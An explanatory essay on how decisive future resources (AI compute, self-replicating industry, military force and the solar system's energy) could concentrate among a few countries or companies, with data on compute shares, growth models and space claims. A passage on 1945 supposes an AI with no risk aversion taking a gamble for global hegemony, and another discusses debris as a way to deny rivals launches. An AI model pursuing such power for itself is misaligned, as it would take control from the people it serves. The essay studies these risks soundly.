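# How control over decisive future resources could concentrate among a few actors, and whether conflict could waste the gains

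## Which resources could be decisive, and what it means to control them

A decisive resource is one whose control largely determines who can shape the long-run future. The usual candidates are advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and the computing power that runs it, industry that can build more of itself without human labour, military force, and the energy and matter of the solar system and beyond. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers who write about these resources worry that a few countries, companies or people could come to hold most of one, and that several powerful holders might fight, race or threaten one another until little remained of what they held. How bad that would be depends on the value at stake, meaning the good the resources could produce if nobody destroyed or misused any of them, as judged by whichever moral or practical view is under discussion.

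### The candidates

The resources that matter most have changed before. The printing press helped to move power from the church towards city merchants, and factory machines moved it from landowners to capitalists, according to *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. A future change could be much faster. In a comment on an online reading group post, KatjaGrace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano raised the possibility that a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could find itself with 90% if the capacity to do AI research suddenly went from a small part of the world economy to most of it. Christiano thought this fairly unlikely, and it would require most people not to see the change coming, since anyone who did could buy in early.

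Computing power (often just "compute") could be decisive because AI systems running on it could come to do most of the world's research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts growth in worldwide human research effort at less than 5% a year, and growth in the total cognitive work AI systems can do at more than 500 times that rate. The difference has little effect on the combined total while AI contributes only a small share. Once AI does about as much work as humans, the total begins to grow at close to the AI rate, and the paper predicts a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. Whoever controlled the chips and the frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time) would then control most of the world's research labour. Progress would be uneven, because mathematics and computer science need little besides thought and simulation, whereas drug development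 and particle physics have to wait for slow or expensive experiments.

Automated industry also matters because physical work requires machines as well as intelligence, and robots and factories that build more robots and factories turn output directly into new labour. National economies have recently doubled in size about every 30 years. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an openly speculative essay from a research organisation, suggests that physical capital could double in about one year after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning here AI that can automate both mental and physical work. The essay notes that most economists expect no great acceleration. If growth became superexponential, with the percentage rate itself rising over time, an early lead in industry could widen.

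Whoever holds military force can take what others produce and stop them from taking it back, so force could substitute for economic size. One participant in KatjaGrace's reading group argued that a project would not need half of world output to prevail, only superiority in some well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to succeed in stealing from others. He estimated that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries if it became a thousand times more productive.

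Space holds far more resources than all of these. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a civilisation that learned to harness the rest could in principle raise its output about a billionfold, provided that raw materials did not run short first. Forethought infers that a country which dominated the solar system would dominate economically, whatever its rivals did on Earth. Nobody yet owns these resources or can reach most of them. They matter now because a lead in AI and industry on Earth might decide who reaches them first.

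### Large shares, domination and lasting leads

The standard vocabulary for control at this scale comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead, in technology or anything else, sufficient to enable its holder "to achieve complete world domination". Whether a lead is decisive depends on the opposition. As EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out, a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder to achieve than destruction. An actor that could wreck civilisation, but would certainly perish in the attempt, does not have a decisive strategic advantage.

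*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton, by contrast, as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and exert effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A dictatorship could qualify, but so could a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than people) that merely enforced a few background rules, or even a moral code that spread until everyone found it worthwhile to follow and enforce it. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach. An actor with a decisive strategic advantage could choose whether to form a singleton, and states could form one by treaty without any of them ever having had such an advantage.

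People discussing concentrated power often confuse holding a large share of something, being able to dominate everyone else, and being able to keep the lead permanently. Each can occur without the others. In the sixteenth century Cortés and Pizarro, with a few hundred Spaniards each, brought down empires of millions while controlling a negligible share of the world's wealth. They had better weapons, but also hostages, European diseases and many local allies, which is why KatjaGrace's readers disagreed about whether the Spanish advantage was decisive.

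The United States had a large lead in 1945, as the only country with atomic bombs, but it did not dominate the world. One reader in the same group supposed that it could have used the bombs to subdue the Soviet Union. Another replied that the Soviets had already recovered from losing much of their territory, army and factories in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled them. Neither claim can be tested, but the monopoly lasted only until the first Soviet test in 1949, so any advantage it gave was temporary. KatjaGrace added that even if the country could have dominated the world this way, a small group inside it would have found that hard to do on its own account.

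A country with a temporary technological lead could make its dominance permanent by claiming most of the available resources. Forethought imagines a country that reaches 90% of world output through better technology. When it approaches the limits of what technology can do and stops growing, the others catch up and its share falls. If it had taken 90% of the solar system's resources while it was ahead, the others could copy every invention and still remain small, because nothing would be left for them to claim. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, reserves the word "extreme" for cases in which an actor acquires power through AI, uses it to disempower most people, and then entrenches the result so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. In the past, entrenchment has tended to fail because rulers died, values drifted, or the officials and soldiers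 on whom a ruler depended withdrew their support. Stead and Hobbs think AI could weaken each of these checks.

Even capturing a very powerful institution may fall well short of this. 80,000 Hours notes that no single institution today makes all the important decisions. A group that seized the world's strongest government would still face every other government.

### How concentrated things are now

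Economic output is still fairly dispersed. According to 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1%. The United States earns about a quarter. With its allies it earns more than half, according to Forethought, so output looks much more concentrated if the alliance is counted as a single actor.

AI computing power is far more concentrated. The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates them from customs records, company accounts and satellite images. Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there. The American share seems to be rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that draws on the same data, gives 60 to 63% a year for 2022 to 2024 and 78% for the first half of 2026. Smuggling makes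 the Chinese figure less certain. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Analysts measure AI computing capacity in H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of the H100, a common AI chip, and adding up the results. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents (*Huawei Horinger*), about 7% of the 1.11 million at the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (*Colossus 2*). Electricity explains only part of the gap. Horinger's computing equipment can draw 170 megawatts, 18% of the 946 available at Colossus 2, and it gets about 40% as much computing from each megawatt.

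"Largest" here refers to computing capacity. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, a site that Amazon and Anthropic run at New Carlisle ranks ahead of Colossus 2. Epoch's database of sites also covers only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. On the import figures, comparing Horinger with Colossus 2 overstates the gap between China and the United States, because China has received about a seventh as much as the United States, twice the ratio between the two sites.

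Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, mostly from these same companies. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI was using about 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that all the leading developers together probably used less than half. A developer that rents can lose its supply when a contract ends, and an owner with no frontier model of its own has only part of what makes compute powerful. It is therefore hard to say which of them controls the compute, and the government of the country where the chips are located also has a claim to control it.

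Further up the supply chain, one or two companies dominate. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors. So the American lead in owning chips depends on factories that are mostly in Taiwan, off the Chinese coast.

None of these shares is settled, because the stock of AI compute is growing so fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, the latest twelve months of sales account for around 60% of all the AI compute ever sold, and a country or company that dominated the next two years of production would own most of the total, whatever its share today. Present shares are therefore better evidence of who is well placed than of who has won. They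 also cover only the first of the candidate resources, since self-replicating industry does not yet exist and almost all of the sun's output goes unused.

### Linear and diminishing value

How much a party would risk for a larger share of resources depends on how much it values having more. If its values are linear, twice the resources are worth twice as much to it. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible to exist might value resources this way, since a second solar system could hold as many lives as the first. If its values are diminishing, each additional unit is worth less to it than the one before. Most people value resources for their own use this way, so a tenth house would matter far less to them than their first.

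Suppose two rivals can either split a prize of 100 units evenly or fight for all of it, with equal chances of winning and, for simplicity, no damage. A linear party values the split at 50 and the fight at half of 100, which is also 50, so it has no preference. A diminishing party, which in this example values any holding at its square root, values the split at the square root of 50, about 7.1, and the fight at half of 10, or 5. It would prefer any guaranteed share above 25 units to the fight.

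Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* recounts that Bostrom has used the same point to explain why people might pass up an opportunity that a machine would take. Humans are wary of staking all their capital on an even chance of doubling it. A participant in KatjaGrace's group applied this to 1945 and argued that the United States would probably have declined a gamble with a 50% chance of global hegemony and a 50% chance of destruction, whereas an AI with no aversion to risk, considering everything it could ever reach in space, might accept.

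The two parties also assess waste differently. If half of the 100 units are destroyed, the linear party counts half the value as lost, while the diminishing party, applying its own valuation to the total, counts a loss of about 29%.

### How conflict loses value

Arms races use up resources even when they don't lead to war, as Bostrom observes. If two rivals each hold 50 units of resources and spend 10 on weapons to deter the other, 80 units remain between them for everything else, and neither is safer than if both had bought no weapons.

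A standoff or a destructive war may also cause a separate loss by delaying the use of a resource that survives intact. If a factory is bombed and its owners rebuild it in ten years, the loss is mostly delay. How much delay matters depends heavily on how a party values different periods. The sun should shine for about five billion more years, so a party that values all periods equally would lose about one part in fifty million of the sun's future output by starting a century late. People alive now, who might otherwise have had cures or riches within their lifetimes, would miss those benefits entirely.

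Damage is permanent if nobody can later undo it, as when a species dies out or matter and energy are lost for good. Rivalry can cause such damage when rivals spend the very resources they are competing for. Bostrom cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which competing colonists, with no authority above them, use up the "cosmic commons" in their hurry to expand.

On a linear view that counts the whole solar system's resources, these losses differ enormously in size. A rivalry that consumed all the sunlight falling on Earth would use less than a billionth of the sun's output for as long as it lasted, while a conflict that permanently ruined a tenth of those resources would destroy a tenth of the total value. On this view, a war fought wholly on Earth would matter mainly because it could affect who, if anyone, went on to use the rest. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today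 would instead give the most weight to the deaths.

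## How one country or company could outgrow the rest of the world

A country could come to control most of the world's resources without fighting anyone if its economy kept growing faster than all the others. In an August 2025 essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson set out the conditions this would require. Growth must accelerate once AI can do most work. The leader, alone or with allies, must reach more than half of world output, be able to manage for a while without everyone else, and stop others from copying its technology. Davidson set aside the possibility that other countries would go to war to stop the leader. He tentatively concluded that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to prevent copying.

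### Why growth might accelerate

In today's economy, extra machines soon run short of people to work with. A workshop that doubles its lathes without hiring anyone gets much less than twice the output, which is why the world's stock of machines has never far outgrown the rest of the economy. If AI and robots could do nearly all the work, this limit would disappear. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that twice as many factories, robots and AI systems would then make twice as much, or more than twice as much if the larger population of AI systems found any way to raise efficiency. With such efficiency gains, each doubling of output would take less time than the one before.

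The same paper gives rough estimates of how fast this growth could be. New power plants and high-tech factories take one to three years to build, and Tesla's Shanghai plant took ten months. If automated factories needed two years to build copies of themselves, and three-quarters of them were doing so at any time, their number would double about every two and a half years. A robot that cost $100,000 and worked five times the hours of an employee on $50,000 a year would pay for itself in under six months. Fruit flies, which have brains, digestion and tools of their own, can double their total mass in less than a week, so physics seems to allow much faster growth, though nobody has built a machine that comes close. Energy would not limit growth early on, because humanity produces only about 0.01% as much energy as reaches the Earth in sunlight. Capturing the light on less than 2% of the oceans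 or deserts would be enough to produce a hundred times more.

In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), Trammell and Korinek reviewed the relevant growth theory and found it a robust result that self-replicating machines would greatly raise the growth rate. For the growth rate to keep rising, technology must also keep improving fast enough, even as new ideas get harder to find. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models this with a standard equation, dA/dt = A^(1−β)E^λ, where A is the quality of software, E is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI systems do the research, so that E grows in proportion to A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises over time if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller.

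For technology as a whole, rather than software alone, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. On those values, a loop running through better technology alone would slow down, so it would also need a growing stock of chips, laboratories and robots. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model reinforcing loops of this sort, in which advances in one field of research speed up others and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh the diminishing returns. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors led to a singularity (the point at which the equations give infinite output) within six years.

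### How a lead widens

Davidson illustrates the effect on rival countries with the equation Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t), where Y0 is a country's starting output, t is time in years, and k is a constant that sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. The economy's growth rate is k times its current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms.

Suppose that k is 0.01 and that two countries, which neither trade nor copy each other, start with outputs of 2 and 1.

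| Year | Output of larger country | Its growth rate | Output of smaller country | Its growth rate | Ratio of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2% | 1 | 1% | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 4% | 1.33 | 1.3% | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 10% | 1.67 | 1.7% | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 100% | 1.96 | 2.0% | 51 |

By year 49 the larger country produces 98% of the total. The smaller one has nearly doubled its output and is on the same path, fifty years behind. At year 50 the formula gives the larger country infinite output, so it can describe a real economy only until some physical limit slows growth.

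A leader could come to dominate with less extreme growth than in the last row. Davidson imagines a leader whose economy is 50% bigger than its rival's while both grow at today's 3% a year, which puts it about 14 years ahead. If both later reach a stage where output doubles every two years, and the leader is still 14 years ahead, it is seven doublings ahead, so its economy is 128 times as large as its rival's.

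Curves of this shape have a poor record as forecasts. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* recounts that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to one to two thousand years of world population data, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The actual population on that date was about eight billion. Growth had slowed from the 1960s onwards as families in richer countries chose to have fewer children, so extra output no longer led to extra people. Davidson argues that AI would restore that link, because a robot factory can turn output into workers whether or not anyone wants a larger family. Growth could still slow if some other link broke.

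### Economists who expect less

Most economists expect AI to raise growth far less than this. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, a White House paper from January 2026, collects estimates of how much AI will add to GDP. Daron Acemoglu expects 0.9 to 1.6% after ten years in the United States, and Goldman Sachs expects 7% worldwide. The highest estimate for AI that replaces only part of human labour, from Aldasoro and colleagues, is 20 to 45% after ten years. These are total gains in the level of output, so even 45% over a decade adds less than four percentage points to annual growth.

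Gains of that size would not let anyone outgrow the world. If the United States, with a quarter of world output, gained the full 45% and every other country gained nothing, its share would rise to about 33%. Davidson's argument therefore depends on almost complete automation, which these forecasters do not assume. The only estimate in the list that does assume it, from a 2001 paper by Robin Hanson, is growth of 45% or more every year. Much of the apparent disagreement about growth comes from disagreement about how much work AI will be able to do.

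The Council thinks events have already ruled out the lowest few estimates, since investment in AI raised American GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. This is weak evidence against the sceptics, because building a data centre counts towards GDP even if the centre never makes anyone more productive.

A more serious reason for doubt is that some tasks may resist automation and hold up the rest. In a model by the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), how much AI could speed up research in a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, and one of those years is a trial nobody can shorten. AI that did everything else instantly would make the process ten times faster, but more capable AI could not speed it up further. Davidson and colleagues found that bottlenecks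 do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. If automation stalled with a few essential tasks left, growth might never accelerate enough for the rest of the argument to matter.

### Trade and the half-way mark

Unlike the countries in the table, real countries trade, and economies that trade freely grow more like a single economy. If the two countries pooled their efforts, they would form an economy of 3, both would grow at 3% from the start, and the ratio between them would stay at 2 to 1. Size still helps, but the advantage comes from the size of the whole trading bloc. If the United States cut itself off while growth accelerated everywhere, the other three-quarters of the world economy could trade among themselves and outgrow it.

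Davidson replies that the argument still works for a country with more than half of world output. Such a country could refuse to trade and still outgrow the rest of the world. The threat of refusing might be enough to secure terms that preserved its lead. The United States cannot use this threat while it produces only a quarter of world output. A century of trade has not given it a majority, and Davidson doubts that it could gain one by bargaining with other countries one at a time.

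A lead in AI might allow one country to outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson cites Britain as a precedent. Its share of world output rose eightfold, which he links to the Industrial Revolution. The United States now produces one unit of output for every three produced elsewhere. If that ratio rose eightfold, to eight for every three, the American share of world output would be about 73%. China produces one unit for every four elsewhere, and the same rise would bring its share to two-thirds.

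The comparison is loose. Davidson's figures for Britain run from 1500 to 1900, so part of its rise came before there were factories, and its share grew only from 1% to 8%. A country can grow from a very small share to a fairly small one without much effect on anyone else, but for the United States to reach 73%, the rest of the world's share would have to fall by almost two-thirds.

A country could pass half of world output more easily with allies. By Davidson's figures, the United States has about 25% of world output, the European Union 15%, Japan 4%, Britain 3%, Canada 2% and Australia 1.5%. These total 50.5% without counting South Korea and others, so a united bloc would already have more than half, though a few defections would bring it back below.

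### The first Great Divergence and a possible second

For centuries most economies grew at similarly slow rates. Then the industrialising countries pulled away from the rest, which historians call the Great Divergence. The Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI will cause a second one. It makes no forecast, because its analysis leaves out artificial general intelligence and covers only what it can measure now. It finds that the United States leads on most measures, followed by China and then the European Union. Private investment in AI in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, although an estimated $56 billion of Chinese public spending in 2025 narrows the gap.

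The gap in what the models can do is much smaller. The Council cites a Microsoft report that found seven countries had a model among the world's top 200, with Israel, the last of the seven, only 11 months behind the United States. Poorer countries had also been catching up economically before AI arrived, as many of them grew faster than the richest economies over the past 25 years.

The divergence that began with the Industrial Revolution supports Davidson's scenario of a bloc outgrowing the rest of the world more than his scenario of a single country doing so. Britain industrialised first, but Germany, the United States and later Japan copied it and caught up, so no single country outgrew the world. Countries that didn't industrialise fell far behind. Income per head in Britain was roughly five times Mali's in 1800 and is roughly 25 times as high today.

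### Doing without everyone else

Even a country with most of the world's output would lack things it needs. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the other steps in chipmaking are spread across the world. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could expand its own chip supply.

Davidson accepts that a country would lose a lot of output by cutting off trade but thinks it might do so anyway. He supposes that a sudden break cuts output to a third everywhere, which would leave each country's share of world output unchanged. A country would recover from that loss in about 19 months if its output was doubling every year, or in 11 days if it was doubling every week. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, so that its output never fell.

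The recovery depends on growth staying fast while the country rebuilds its lost industries, but fast growth would need those same industries. The losses might also be unequal. If a leader with 60% of world output lost two-thirds of its production and everyone else lost half of theirs, the leader would produce only as much as the rest of the world combined. The United States seems to be trying to reduce this danger by maintaining close ties with its suppliers. The Council of Economic Advisers describes Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains whose members include Japan, which makes chip-making equipment, and Qatar, which invests in data centres.

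### Copying the leader

Followers can grow more easily than leaders because they can copy what others have discovered. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades this way. Davidson found this the most convincing objection to his argument and remained unsure whether the argument still held.

He lists many ways for rivals to learn from whoever leads in AI. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph of performance against computing power, and that graph alone made similar systems easier to build. Customers who buy access to a model can train other models on its answers. A rival can also buy a chip or a robot and take it apart.

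Ordinary business would spread the technology even without theft. AI can supply thought in abundance, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States. The most profitable use of an American system might be to instruct workers in a German factory on how to build better robots, which would leave Germany with robots that could build more. If only one American company sold such a system, it could perhaps keep most of the profit, but if several were competing, the German factory owners might keep most of it. Every such deal makes both firms richer, but the buyer's neighbours also learn something from it, and no individual seller has a reason to count that against the deal.

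To outgrow the rest of the world, a government would have to forbid sales that its own companies want to make. Davidson thinks a small group that had seized power might do this, as might an American-led bloc that extended the existing controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. Current American policy mostly favors exports, since the Council of Economic Advisers describes the administration's aim as global dominance through technology exports.

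An episode in July 2026 showed how hard American companies can be to coordinate. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American ones. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), the White House accused Chinese firms of illicit distillation (training a model on the output of another) and hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive published a letter against restrictions on open models, which Microsoft and IBM signed. Google and OpenAI joined a day later, and by the end of the week the letter had 235 corporate signatories. They were defending the use of foreign models at home, which is easier than defending the sale of secrets abroad, but the government would need many of the same companies to cooperate.

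### Whether a small lead would be enough

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecasting scenario AI 2027, argued in the comments on Davidson's essay that copying by rivals would hardly matter. People leak secrets, spy and take products apart at a human pace. If one country made progress at 100 times the normal speed, a rival's engineers would still need months or years to understand a new product, and it would be obsolete before they could make their own. Leaks would also become rarer, because few humans would know anything worth leaking. At that speed, a six-month lead would be worth about 50 years of ordinary progress, and Kokotajlo asked what a small country's army could do to a large country's army from 50 years earlier. He thought even a small nation could outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps only months, and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

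Davidson answered that the followers would have AI too, and that it should speed up copying at least as much as inventing, because people copying a product start with clues its inventor did not have. Kokotajlo replied that the followers' AI would be six months behind, which would make it far worse in a fast enough takeoff. Davidson then estimated that a six-month lead in such a takeoff might give the leader roughly a thousand times more researchers, each thinking four times faster and much more cleverly. He conceded that a country that far behind might well copy too slowly.

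Davidson expected the followers to catch up in AI once software stopped improving so quickly, and to catch up in industry as well if the industrial expansion still had years to run. Kokotajlo expected the rapid software progress and the industrial expansion to overlap, so that the leader would already own most of the useful machinery by the time software slowed. But he also considered a case in which Israel had 5% of the world's computing power and a six-month lead over the United States, which had more than ten times as much computing power. He admitted that the Americans would probably catch up quite fast.

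### How fast AI spread in 2026

The evidence so far comes mostly from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The machine-learning engineer Sebastian Raschka measured how long each took to match the best model then available to the public from companies that keep their weights private. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026), the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when it came out. By 3 December 2026 it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows until the next open model arrives. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at release, and Amazon's Ergo was 175.

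Other measurements give longer lags, but most also show the lag shrinking. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates open models, used the length of the tasks that models can complete to estimate a lag of 4.4 months.

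These figures may understate how far the followers lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on public questions but eight to ten months on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that this model was about six months behind in practice and thought that its makers had distilled part of its ability from Anthropic's Claude. He added that models now improve more in a month than they used to, so a shorter lag in time need not mean a smaller gap in ability. Raschka's comparison covers only models that the public can use. A company that kept its best system to itself would have a longer lead than any of these figures indicate.

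A copied model is also of limited use without chips to run it on. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla's listed setup for running it needs 64 or more AI chips. The best open model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top of Mozilla's chart. China has fewer chips than the United States, so it could run only about a seventh as many copies of an equally good model as the United States could.

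American export controls limit how many advanced chips China can buy, but they also pushed Chinese developers to design models that need less computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. Chinese models' lag behind American ones shrank while the controls were in force, though it might have shrunk faster without them.

Davidson seems to be right that knowledge of how to build AI spreads quickly by default. Whether a three-month lag is short enough to stop a leader pulling away depends on the speed of growth. If output doubles every year, the economy of a country three months behind is about 16% smaller than it would otherwise be. If output doubles every month, its economy is an eighth of the leader's, even if it copies everything perfectly. So the 2026 evidence counts against a leader pulling away at anything like present speeds,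 but it is little guide to what would happen at the speeds Kokotajlo has in mind.

### What the winners might do next

If a bloc succeeded in all this, some of its members could then use the same strategy against the others. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the world economy. Any 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

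Davidson suggests several reasons why they might take the risk anyway. Some people accept such risks, as coup plotters do. The members might use AI to bind themselves never to split again, or share an ideology, such as democracy, that no smaller faction could use against the rest. And if the winner is a single country, its government can stop half of the economy from breaking away. Davidson found shared ideology and government power the most convincing. But government power can't hold an alliance together, because an alliance has no government above it, and an alliance is the only candidate that has half of world output today.

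Outgrowing the world might not bring control of it. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either country because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson accepted that his essay should have addressed this, but replied that a country so far ahead in wealth would also be far ahead in technology and could probably disable those weapons at some point. Another reader added that a nuclear attack would matter little to a country that had moved most of its industry into space. Until one of these happened, the leading country would have most of the world's wealth but not a decisive strategic advantage.

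### One company

Davidson also asks whether a single company could outgrow everyone else. It would first need a monopoly on the most capable AI. It might gain that monopoly by being the first to automate its own research, and keep it for months or years by buying most of the world's chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. It would then control nearly all of the world's effective thinking, since AI would be doing most of it, but almost none of the world's factories, machines and buildings.

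That physical capital is worth about $400 trillion, which Davidson estimates as four times the world's yearly output of $100 trillion. No company could buy more than a small part of it, but suppose one acquired $1 trillion of capital that could replicate itself. After nine doublings it would have $512 trillion, more than everyone else combined. If rivals were going to catch up in AI nine months later, the capital would have to double every month on average, though the first doubling could take a little over two months if the later ones came steadily faster.

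Davidson expected a doubling time of one year just after artificial general intelligence arrived. Nine doublings would then take nine years, and the rest of the world would be growing too, so he thought the company probably would not outgrow it. He later edited the essay to say that he had started counting too early, because the outcome would be decided after the company's AI had finished improving itself. By then it would be far more capable and would have had longer to experiment with robots.

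A company has one advantage over a country in that it can decide as a single body not to sell anything that would help others catch up. But it would need machines and know-how from firms such as ASML, which could demand a large share of the gains or wait a few months and deal with a rival. Its home government would also have strong reasons to intervene before the company could turn its industry to making weapons. In the comments on his essay, Davidson concluded that the most plausible scenario was perhaps one in which the company had a six-month lead, $250 billion of starting capital, and robots that doubled in number every month at first and then faster. The company would need eleven doublings from that starting capital. He still thought a company probably wouldn't outgrow the world, but considered it more likely than when he wrote the essay.

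## Who gets resources that nobody yet owns

Davidson's Forethought essay also argues that a country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming unowned resources, chiefly in space. This argument does not depend on the leader keeping secrets, because followers can copy its inventions but not its territory.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives Russia as a precedent. Between the mid-1500s and 1900, it grew from a modest regional tsardom into an empire with 50 times the territory, partly because it had better weapons. Russia is still powerful, largely because of that land, even though the tsars and the Soviet Union are gone. But while Russia has more land than any other country, its economy is about a fifteenth the size of America's. Once factories and knowledge mattered more to output than land did, holding land no longer secured a lasting share of income. Claims in space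 would secure one only if energy and raw materials limited production, which seems likely if technology had stopped improving.

### Taking 60% or taking 90%

Suppose one country produces 60% of world output when industry in space becomes practical. If every country can claim resources in proportion to its strength, the leader takes 60% of the solar system. This preserves its lead without enlarging it. If there were no new resources to claim, the other countries would eventually copy the leader's technology, and its share might drift back to a quarter. Even with proportional claims, the leader would be well short of domination, since the others together would have two-thirds as many resources as it does.

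If whoever arrives first can take nearly everything, the same country's share rises from 60% to more than 90%. Davidson thinks it is plausible that space would work this way but does not try to settle the question.

Who gets unclaimed resources in space depends heavily on how fast machines there could build more machines. Suppose two sides account for 60% and 40% of output, each sends a first shipment of machines in proportion to its output, and all the machines multiply at the same rate until nothing is left to claim. If both sides start together, they finish with 60% and 40% of the resources. For the leader to finish with 90%, the ratio between the two sides' shares must rise from 1.5 to 9, which takes a head start of about 2.6 doublings. To finish with 99%, the leader needs a head start of about six doublings.

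| Time for space industry to double | Head start needed for 90% | Head start needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 11 weeks | 6 months |
| 1 year | 2.6 years | 6 years |
| 10 years | 26 years | 60 years |

A three-month lead, roughly the lag of the best open AI models in late 2026, would be enough in the top row but almost useless in the bottom row.

Nobody has built such machines, though engineers have studied them for decades. *Design Limits on Large Space Stations* (2024) describes a 1980 NASA study of a lunar factory that would copy itself, starting from a 100-tonne seed. Philip Metzger's team later proposed starting with robots that made machines roughly as advanced as those of the eighteenth century, and found that a self-replicating industry could develop in a few decades. A start that slow would give rivals years to respond. If a 100-tonne seed were enough, any country that could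 land that much on the Moon could begin, so starting early would matter more than having the most rockets.

### Shutting others out

A leader might also try to stop others from leaving Earth. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a rough research note, estimates whether debris in low orbit could do this. The expected number of fatal collisions per launch is nσvT, where n is the density of dangerous fragments, σ is the rocket's cross-section, v is the relative speed of rocket and fragments, and T is the time the rocket spends in the debris zone. A rocket bound for deep space crosses that zone in about eight minutes, whereas a satellite stays there for years. At present, debris would destroy about one launch in two million. Even if a runaway chain of collisions made the zone 500,000 times as dangerous, 78% of launches would get through, and the cost per successful launch would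 rise by about 28%.

Someone who released debris on purpose could do more damage. On the note's most pessimistic assumptions, about 6,000 tonnes of millimetre-sized grains would cause an average of one fatal collision per launch. But small grains soon fall back into the atmosphere, so the attacker would have to keep replacing them. The grains would also spread around the whole planet, and there is no single route to space that the attacker could block instead. Rivals could also add shielding. Because the debris would block the attacker's own launches too, the tactic makes sense only for someone with a settlement beyond Earth that no longer needs supplies from Earth.

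Other ways of keeping rivals out of space may work better than debris. *Could space debris block access to outer space?*, a summary of the same research, mentions that armed forces already study how to shoot down long-range missiles while their engines are still burning, and a rocket carrying mining robots is an easier target than a missile. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that an established industry off Earth would also have an advantage because latecomers would have to climb out of Earth's gravity to reach it. But a country that shoots down other countries' rockets has started a war, so the leader could no longer claim to be outgrowing its rivals peacefully.

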